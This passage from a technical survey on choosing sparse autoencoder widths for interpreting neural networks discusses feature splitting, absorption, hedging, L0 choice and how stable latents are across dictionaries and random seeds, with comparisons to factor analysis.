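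The Gemma results include SAEs of only two widths for most layers, which is enough to estimate a slope but not a floor. A high floor makes the slope look shallower, so part of the apparent effect of curvature on the exponent is probably an effect on the floor. Google also used different amounts of training data for different widths, so the curves don't isolate the effect of width. If the general pattern is correct, though, a rule such as "widen the dictionary until 80 percent of the variance is explained" would give very different widths at different layers, and some layers might never reach 80 percent.

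### Counting the active latents

Another possible rule is to widen the dictionary until the number of active latents stops rising. This works in Dorrell's example of points that form a cross, where the count stops at four.

It failed in *ELROND*, where Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) studied a diffusion model, a network that generates images from text. They generated many images of a monster from the same prompt. For pairs of these images, they calculated the change to the representation of the word "monster" that would push the first image towards the second. They then trained SAEs of six widths on 50,000 of these changes, with k = 32, and counted the latents that were active on at least one change.

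| Width | Active latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

The widest dictionary was 32 times as large as the narrowest and had about six times as many active latents. Each doubling of the width increased the count by 41 to 49 percent, with no sign of a plateau. Skierś and colleagues chose the narrowest dictionary because it used the largest share of its latents. That is a reasonable way to save computation, but the share was still rising as the dictionary narrowed, so an even narrower one might have used a larger share.

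They also applied principal component analysis to data of the same kind, keeping components with more than 2.5 times the average variance. This is effectively Kaiser's rule with a cutoff of 2.5 instead of 1. This rule kept 74 components for the monster, while an SAE with 2,048 latents had 1,425 active ones.

The number of active latents depends on how the researcher trains the SAE as well as on the data. Gao and colleagues' countermeasures, for example, greatly reduced the number of latents that died. The count also depends on how much data the researcher examines. Skierś and colleagues looked for activity on 50,000 inputs, while Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead only after it had been inactive for 10 million tokens. A researcher could ignore latents active on fewer than, say, one input in 10,000, but the count would then depend on that cutoff.

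## How latents split, absorb one another and merge as width changes

Changing a dictionary's width can also change how its latents divide up the same features. Researchers have described four such changes. In splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. In composition, latents for combinations of features replace latents for the separate features. In absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases where a more specific latent fires instead. In hedging, the dictionary is too narrow, so one latent mixes features that tend to occur together. Each of these changes can lower the training loss, so better optimization would not prevent them.

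### Splitting and composition

The best-known example of splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues. A narrow SAE had one latent for text in base64, a code that represents files as long strings of letters and digits. A wider SAE had separate latents for the digits, the letters and the ASCII characters in such text.

To see why the loss falls, suppose these three kinds of base64 text produce activation vectors of length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.8. A single latent minimizes the squared error by pointing in the direction of their average, which leaves an error of 0.13 on each. Using a separate latent for each kind removes this error. Only one of the three is active at a time, so L0 stays the same, and the L1 penalty rises only from 0.93 to 1. Splitting therefore lowers the total loss at any λ small enough to leave the latents active.

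As with tiling, an extra latent can either split a feature that is already represented or represent a missing one. Each extra latent for base64 reduces the loss by about 0.07 whenever base64 occurs, while a latent for a missing feature of length 1 reduces it by about 1 whenever that feature occurs. Splitting base64 becomes the better choice once every missing feature is less than one fifteenth as common as base64.

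Composition affects features that vary independently, such as the topics and tones in the earlier example. A smaller example shows how it begins. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction and a strength of 1. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, reproduce every input with two active, for an L1 penalty of 2. With eight latents, the dictionary can replace "red" with "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle", which lowers the average penalty to 1.80. With nine, it can have one latent for each combination, which lowers the penalty to √2, or 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect in all three cases.

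Whenever two latents with different directions are active on one input, a single latent pointing toward their sum can likewise replace them with less total activation because, as Dorrell points out, a straight path to a point is shorter than one with a bend. For two latents of equal strength, the reduction is 29 percent if their directions are perpendicular but only 5 percent if the cosine between them is 0.8. Encoding combinations requires a much wider SAE, however. With five properties of ten values each, 50 latents can represent the values separately, but representing every combination takes 100,000. Dorrell credits Demian Till with arguing in 2024 that an SAE with enough latents will encode combinations instead of the features themselves.

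### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, study a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without it. Their example is a network that represents both "starts with S" and the word "short". Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, both of length 1 and perpendicular. The dictionary has one latent for each, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child's latent has absorbed:

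parent's latent: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

child's latent: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

When the parent occurs alone, its latent has an activation of 1 and the child's latent is off. When both occur, the parent's latent drops to 1 − δ and the child's is 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every δ, but the activations sum to 2 − δ. If the parent occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with the child on 10 percent, the average L1 penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 × (2 − δ). It falls from 0.5 without absorption (δ = 0) to 0.4 at δ = 1, where the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present, as in the earlier example of dogs and labradors.

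The child's decoder direction in this construction has length √(1 + δ²). If the SAE requires unit-length directions, the child's activation must rise to √(1 + δ²) to compensate, so the penalty on inputs with both features becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). The average penalty at δ = 1 is then 0.44 instead of 0.40. This shrinks the reduction from 0.1 to 0.06, but the penalty still falls throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

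Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction. If the parent varied in strength, absorption was only partial, because the child's latent added a fixed amount of the parent's direction, which was sometimes too little. With both features at full strength, the parent's latent supplied the rest by activating weakly, at 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not activate.

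### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by giving it prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect that first letter from the activation vector at the word, then found the SAE latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe. They did this for Google's SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and no SAE identified first letters as well as the probes.

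One latent in the third layer looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A different latent, which detected variants of "short", fired instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching it off had little effect, so the model was using the part of the latent that represented the letter.

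A researcher who looked only at the words that most strongly activate the main latent would have missed this gap. But the latents for some letters had split harmlessly. One SAE had a latent for words starting with a lowercase l and another for words starting with a capital L, and a researcher who finds both can use them together.

The absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but for which none of the letter's main latents activates and a single other latent represents the letter instead. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Two widths are too few to show how fast the rate rises with width, but the increase fits the derivation, because a child feature can absorb its parent only if it has its own latent. The true rates are probably higher, since the measure excludes cases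 where several latents share the absorbed letter or the main latent activates weakly.

### Which dependencies make features split

Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries, which rules out a latent that fires only while another is active, also covers other kinds of dependence. For two latents whose directions meet at an angle θ, a solution can be optimal only if −cos θ lies within the range that

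(activation of the second latent)/(its average activation) − 1

covers on inputs where the first latent is off. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged.

If the first latent stands for dogs and the second for labradors, the expression is always −1 when the dog latent is off, so the two directions would have to be identical. If the second latent instead stands for fish, which appear on 30 percent of inputs with a strength of 1 and never together with dogs, the expression ranges from −1 to 2.3 when the dog latent is off, so the two directions can be at any angle. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, like dogs and fish.

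Correlation alone doesn't make features split in this theory. Two features can almost always occur together and still satisfy the condition, as long as each sometimes reaches its full range while the other is absent. The condition fails for certain angles if one feature limits the range of the other. For example, if at least one of two latents is always active, their directions cannot be closely aligned.

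Satisfying the condition does not guarantee that a pair of latents is optimal, and a few exceptions to a hierarchy may not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data in which the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time. The parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone.

Further splitting may not give every child a clean latent either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of data points. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so one latent can isolate labradors only if a flat boundary separates them from everything else. Requiring several latents to be active together can isolate labradors in more cases, but if other dogs lie in the space between the labradors, widening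 the dictionary to add more latents will not exclude those dogs.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary may reduce absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that it causes a different error. In the same data as before, the parent appears alone on 30 percent of inputs and both features appear on 10 percent. If the autoencoder has only one latent and no bias terms, a latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child and has an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it towards the child slightly worsens the reconstruction when the parent is alone but improves it when both are present. The best direction is f₁ + 0.30f₂, scaled to length 1, with an error of 0.07. This is the first principal component of the data, calculated without subtracting the mean.

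| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | L1 penalty | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Parent mixed with child (hedging) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Parent and child | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Parent absorbed by child | 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.4 |

At both widths, a dictionary that misrepresents the features has a lower loss than the one a researcher would want. A stronger sparsity penalty barely reduces hedging here, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one. The mixing is worse if the child is more common. With the percentages reversed, the best direction is f₁ + 0.85f₂, and the latent hardly distinguishes the parent from the child.

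Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not hierarchical. In an experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the second feature occurred on 20 percent of the inputs that contained the first feature and 10 percent of those that did not. The single latent again mixed the two, unless the L1 penalty was high. When the researchers reversed these percentages, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature, and a higher penalty did not help. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly in both cases.

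One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training both the enlarged SAE and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents contained part of what the new ones represent, their decoder directions should lose that part. The hedging score is how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus their movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the score was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested.

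In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent the stylesheets that web pages load. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. This parent latent seems to have included part of its child's direction because of hedging, then lost it once the child had its own latent.

A researcher can therefore narrow the dictionary to reduce absorption or widen it to reduce hedging, but no width removes both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several widths together, reduce absorption but increase hedging in their narrow inner levels.

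### The wrong L0 also mixes features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that even a dictionary with exactly as many latents as there are features can mix them if L0 is wrong. Mixing can lower the reconstruction error, as it does in the earlier example of colours and shapes. Suppose that a TopK autoencoder has the correct six latents but can activate only one per input. It reconstructs either the colour or the shape and leaves a squared error of 1. If its latents stood for six of the nine combinations instead, it would reconstruct those six exactly and leave an error of 1.5 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.5.

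Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents on artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures of features, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have chosen the mixed latents over the correct dictionary.

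In a smaller experiment with two of five features active on average, they started training from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8. Training moved away from the correct solution. Each latent took on positive amounts of features that were positively correlated with its own and negative amounts of negatively correlated ones. When the features were uncorrelated, no mixing occurred.

The right L0 depends on the width, so the two have to be chosen together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, though some hedging remained. A researcher who holds L0 fixed while varying the width, as Engels and colleagues did for their error curve, may have the right L0 at one width and the wrong one at another.

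In a real network, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

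However, some of the cosine curves were nearly flat over a wide range, so the researchers consider the measure better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest letter latents at lower values on one of the same two models, with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100 depending on the layer. The best L0 may differ between features, in which case a single setting is too low for some latents and too high for others.

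### Counterparts in factor analysis

Hedging is the closest match to an error in factor analysis. An analyst who extracts too few factors also gets a mixture of the real ones, because one direction has to reduce the error for several causes at once. Splitting resembles what happens to a factor when the analyst extracts too many, but a split factor may reflect only chance differences in the sample, while the three base64 latents reflect real differences in the text. Composition is more like a rotation, since it describes the same data along different directions, but it needs more latents and changes the sparsity penalty. Absorption has no exact counterpart, because a factor doesn't switch off for some people. Something similar happens when rotation towards simple structure spreads the variance of a general factor over the specific ones. The advice to err towards too many factors does not apply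 to SAEs, since a latent with absorbed exceptions looks normal.

### Why the training loss cannot choose the width

A latent can also split into latents that don't match any meaningful subtypes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small's activations for sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The network represents which name came first, a property with only two values. The SAEs often used ten or more latents for it, each active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. SAEs with different random seeds or training data had similar latents more often than expected by chance, so overfitting is not the whole explanation.

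Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data from two Gaussian clusters, each with the same spread in every direction. The ideal SAE has two latents, one for each cluster. But for any λ, a suitably constructed random SAE with enough latents has a lower total loss, even with unlimited training data.

The ideal SAE has a higher loss because it leaves the spread within each cluster unexplained. Suppose the clusters are Gaussian, with 100 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, and the SAE gains a latent whose direction is perpendicular to both cluster centres. For a data point at a distance r > λ/2 along this direction, the best activation is r − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (r − λ/2)². A Gaussian cluster has some points beyond any distance, so the new latent lowers the average loss whatever λ is.

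There are 98 perpendicular directions of this kind, and each can have two opposite latents. The ideal SAE has a squared error of 98 in these directions. Adding all 196 latents lowers the loss by 41 if λ is 1 and by 1.1 if λ is 4. Any other set of 98 perpendicular axes in the same space would lower the loss by the same amount, so the added latents do not correspond to anything in particular.

A researcher who trained SAEs of many widths on these data and kept the one with the lowest loss would therefore never choose two latents. Testing on new data would not help, because the extra latents reduce the loss there too. The L1 penalty depends on how active the latents are, so adding a latent does not in itself increase it, whereas AIC and BIC penalize every parameter.

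In factor analysis, a one-factor model fits the covariance matrix of the same data exactly. The factor captures the difference between the clusters, and Ψ holds the spread within them, a variance of 1 for each variable. A second factor would not improve the fit in the population. An SAE has no Ψ, so this spread counts as reconstruction error, and adding latents keeps reducing it.

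## Whether dictionaries of different widths find the same features

Researchers can't use the training loss to choose a width, but they might be able to use agreement between dictionaries. If every wide enough dictionary contained the same latents for common features and differed only in how many rare ones it added, the exact width would matter little, because a smaller dictionary would miss only rare features. But if the latents keep changing as the dictionary widens, each width gives a different description of the same network.

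Leask and colleagues found that the latents keep changing as the dictionary widens, and they doubt that any width yields what they call canonical units. A canonical set of latents would be unique, complete (missing no features) and atomic (no latent breaks down into simpler ones). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such units may exist and that wider dictionaries recover more of them.

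### Stitching latents from one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by copying latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a method they call stitching. If a copied latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information the narrower SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the two dictionaries probably overlap. For example, when the narrower SAE already reconstructs a feature at its full strength of 1, a copied latent for the same feature raises the total to 2.

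They applied this to their GPT-2 Small dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they compared the decoder direction of each latent in the wider SAE with the closest direction in the narrower one. They called a latent novel if the cosine between the two was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent if it was higher. In the blog post that introduced the method, Bussmann and Leask give results for copying single latents from a dictionary of 1,536 latents into one of 768.

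| Type of latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

The cutoff correctly predicted the direction of the change for 80 percent of the latents, but almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the cutoff somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for two of Google's SAEs. Shi and colleagues point out that the cosines vary continuously, so the line between the two groups is partly the researchers' choice.

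One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower SAE fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the novel latent is only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, about half the difference in error between the two dictionaries. The narrower dictionary was therefore incomplete, as Peng and colleagues would also expect.

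Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the narrower SAE, since adding them would represent the same information twice. This swap almost always lowered L0, so reconstruction latents mostly represent information the narrower SAE already captured, but more sparsely. Some resembled several of the narrower SAE's latents at once, as one would expect from composition.

### Breaking latents into simpler ones

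Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four of its 2,304 latents, and explained 55 percent of their variance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent.

Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates, it was right 73 percent of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which supports the view that wide dictionaries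 contain combinations of features that narrower ones represent separately.

However, the meta-SAE describes only the decoder's weights, and Shi and colleagues note that the test involves neither activations nor interventions on the network. Latents can share a direction for reasons other than composition. In the earlier example of three latents for base64 text, any two have a cosine of 0.8, so a single meta-latent pointing along their average would explain 87 percent of their variance. This percentage would be the same whether the network combines a base64 feature with others or has three similar features.

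Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. They claim that widening an SAE is unlikely to find canonical units, but leave open whether such units exist.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from the assumption that a correct dictionary exists. Their postulate is that a network represents every input x as

f(x) = Az(x)

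where A has M columns, the atomic directions, and z(x) contains the strengths of the atomic features, of which at most K are active at once. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels out. This is a stricter form of the spark condition in Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem.

That theorem compares dictionaries of the same size, while Peng and colleagues compare different sizes. They prove that no dictionary can reproduce every f(x) with fewer than K active latents, and that a dictionary with fewer than M latents must sometimes activate at least 2K of them to do so. With M latents and K active, only the atomic dictionary can reproduce every f(x). In their analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save space with a single word for the pair, but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

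The theorem requires every group of K features to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. This rules out the earlier dictionary of 100 latents for combinations of topic and tone, which worked only because each topic and tone had a fixed strength. If the strengths vary independently, each combination covers part of a plane, which a single latent can't reproduce.

A practical SAE will have fewer latents than there are features, so Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active. For a dictionary with m latents, let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible recovers feature i if

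pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C depends on how close a match the researcher wants, but not on m or M. The reason is that a dictionary consisting of the m most common features would make errors only when rarer ones occur. A near-optimal dictionary therefore can't afford to misrepresent a feature that is much more common than all of those rarer ones combined. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of recovered features gets longer.

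In practice, the guarantee covers few features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition covers about √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, it covers only 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share, so Peng and colleagues expect a stronger theorem is possible.

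The recovery principle also requires each feature to occur sometimes without each of the others, which a parent and child feature never satisfy. Peng and colleagues therefore prove another version for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but not the right directions, because for a parent with direction a₁ and a child with direction a₂,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

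for any λ. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which weakens the parent's latent when the child is present. The theorem excludes it by allowing the child to be stronger than the parent. The parent's activation would then have to fall below zero, which an SAE does not allow. Whether features in real networks vary this freely is unknown.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine can use to find texts with similar meanings. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on embeddings of about 90 million texts. They raised k, the number of active latents, from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest two.

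A latent counted as persistent if every wider SAE had a matching latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their decoder directions. Some of the Gemini dictionaries were also retrained with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Match at the same width with a new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
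| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

Chance can't explain these matches. The embeddings have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, and random directions in that many dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.1. A large part of each dictionary therefore persists at greater width. When the researchers increased k to 128 in the dictionary of 4,096 latents, the persistent share fell to 59 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for Nemotron.

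Latents seem to fail to persist for different reasons at different widths. At 512, retraining finds 92 percent of the latents again, but many of them are missing from wider dictionaries, as one would expect if a narrow dictionary reliably mixes features that wider ones separate. At 32,768, only 54 percent reappear even in another SAE of that width, so most of the loss has little to do with widening. At 4,096, retraining could account for about half of the loss. One latent at this width fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the widest dictionary has separate latents for these.

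The theory also predicts that common features persist more often than rare ones. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time. The relationship was weaker in the narrowest dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as data sets built from Wikipedia and data sets with no Wikipedia text. Between 26 and 59 percent of the latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. The match rate for principal components was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero. However, principal components are a weak baseline, because when several have similar variances, a small change in the data can rotate them into one another, even if the space they span stays the same.

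### Parent features that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues predict that a parent feature lost to feature splitting will return as the dictionary widens further, although researchers often describe splitting as permanent, with latents becoming more specific at greater widths. If a dictionary has only one latent for a family of features, hedging mixes the parent with its children in that latent. With two latents for a parent and two children, the best arrangement is one latent for each combination of parent and child, so no latent fires for the whole family. With three, the parent can have its own latent again.

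They tested this on categories with known hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. For each category, they chose the latent that best identified its members in one set of examples and tested it on another set. Average performance was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of all three hierarchies. For some prefixes, though, the parent's score fell before it rose as width increased. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words that activated the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a".

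| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, and the parent latent missed most of these words. The parent detected them again at 131,072 latents, but k had also quadrupled. When Peng and colleagues set k to 128 at every width, the drop in the parent's performance disappeared. The parent's recovery is therefore better evidence that k was too low in the narrower dictionaries than that greater width restores lost features. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from setting k too low.

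This could explain part of their disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries had an L0 of about 35 to 44 at every width. Leask and colleagues also trained with an L1 penalty, which favours combined latents, while Peng and colleagues minimized reconstruction error alone. Neither group tested the other's setup. Peng and colleagues also used a different kind of network, an embedding model, which learns to place texts on similar subjects close together. This may produce cleaner features than a layer of a language model, whose activations may also include a dense component. Peng and colleagues suggest testing language model activations next.

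Some evidence from a language model points the other way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it, using Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents but only 0.85 to 0.87 with one million. A higher L0 improved sensitivity at each width, but across an L0 range of 20 to 200, no SAE with a million latents matched the narrower ones. These averages include the wide dictionary's many new latents, so they don't show that any particular parent latent got worse.

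### How similar two matching latents are

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, since it allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. If "red" and "circle" have perpendicular directions, a latent that combines them equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each and would count as a match for either. Persistence by this measure therefore does not rule out composition.

Latents with similar directions can also fire on different inputs. The "a" latent at width 2,048 counts as a match for its counterpart at 131,072 because their cosine is about 0.92, even though it fires on only 24 percent of the "ab" words. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, the persistent share at width 4,096 was 60 percent for Gemini and 66 percent for Nemotron.

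Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity of two latents' directions and the similarity of their activations do not constrain each other. Even in SAEs that reconstruct their data perfectly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Activation similarity can also miss splitting. If a latent splits into two parts that contribute equally, its activation similarity with each part is √(1/2), or 0.71, which passes the usual cutoff. With three equal parts, the similarity is 0.58, which falls below it.

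### Retraining at the same width

Some differences between SAEs of different widths come from their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect of these weights by training pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs and calculated how often each latent reappeared.

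| Source | Network | SAE type | Width | Latents that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | L1 penalty | 3,072 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,072 | 30% |

The networks and methods differ, but Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as width increased when they changed nothing else. More training raised agreement, and a larger k lowered it. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the effect of k, so although a higher k may reduce splitting, it also makes the dictionary depend more on its starting weights. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the latents in each appeared in no other, and many of these were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers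 a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They found an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched latents, also for Pythia 160M. That average is compatible with a much lower share of latents above a cutoff, and their SAEs were half as wide and trained on a different part of the network. Like Peng and colleagues, they found that common features are more stable. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

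Wide dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree poorly even when each has found the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with them, but the agreement between two such dictionaries was only 0.77. The extra latents had no features left to represent, so they differed from seed to seed.

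High agreement can be just as misleading. A researcher who chose the width with the most stable latents would probably pick a very narrow dictionary, such as the one with 512 latents, where 92 percent reappeared but only 59 percent persisted. Velicer's rule in factor analysis can also give a stable but wrong answer.

The evidence is mixed on which type of SAE finds the same features more consistently across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs with an L1 penalty, compared with 52 percent with TopK, but the L1 version explained less of the variance. Song and colleagues tuned each type for consistency and found that TopK was the more consistent type.

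### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

About 10 percent of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment almost never reappeared in other runs, but as a group these unstable latents occupied a similar part of the activation space in every run. The leading directions of the unstable latents from one seed explained those from another seed almost as well as the second seed's own leading directions did. This part of the space is still large, though. Its effective dimension is about 60 percent of the full space, compared with 80 percent for stable latents.

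Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same subspace but choose different axes within it, though they do not claim that this explains every unstable latent. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, while latents for the 20 in the plane, which violate the spark condition, reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a similar freedom in the choice of axes within groups of latents that fire together. Factor analysts have the same problem when they agree on the number of factors but not on the rotation.

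Stable latents also matter more to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and switched off some latents. Switching off stable latents damaged the predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, although stable latents were only about 2.4 times as common. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, so stability does not come from the text alone.

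This is better evidence that the network uses these directions than matching alone, which Peng and colleagues rely on. But it doesn't show that the network treats each latent as a separate unit. Switching off a latent for "red circle" would also harm the predictions of a network that represents "red" and "circle" separately.

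## Random baselines and description length as rules for width

Matching latents across SAEs shows which ones recur, but not how many latents an SAE should have. Factor analysts have two general ways to choose the number of factors. Parallel analysis compares the real data with random data, and information criteria such as AIC and BIC penalize each parameter. Researchers have tried both ideas on SAEs, although they have mostly used random baselines to evaluate trained SAEs rather than to choose their width.

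### Random vectors in place of activations

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Horn's procedure. They trained TopK SAEs of different widths, with k = 32, on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the same size as GPT-2 Small's activation vectors. The error fell as a power of width, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2's activations. Ignoring any floor on the error, halving it takes about 14 times as many latents on the activations and more than 30 million times as many on the random vectors.

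The activations therefore contain structure that a wider dictionary can use. Gao and colleagues ran the comparison to explain the floor in their error curves, not to choose a width.

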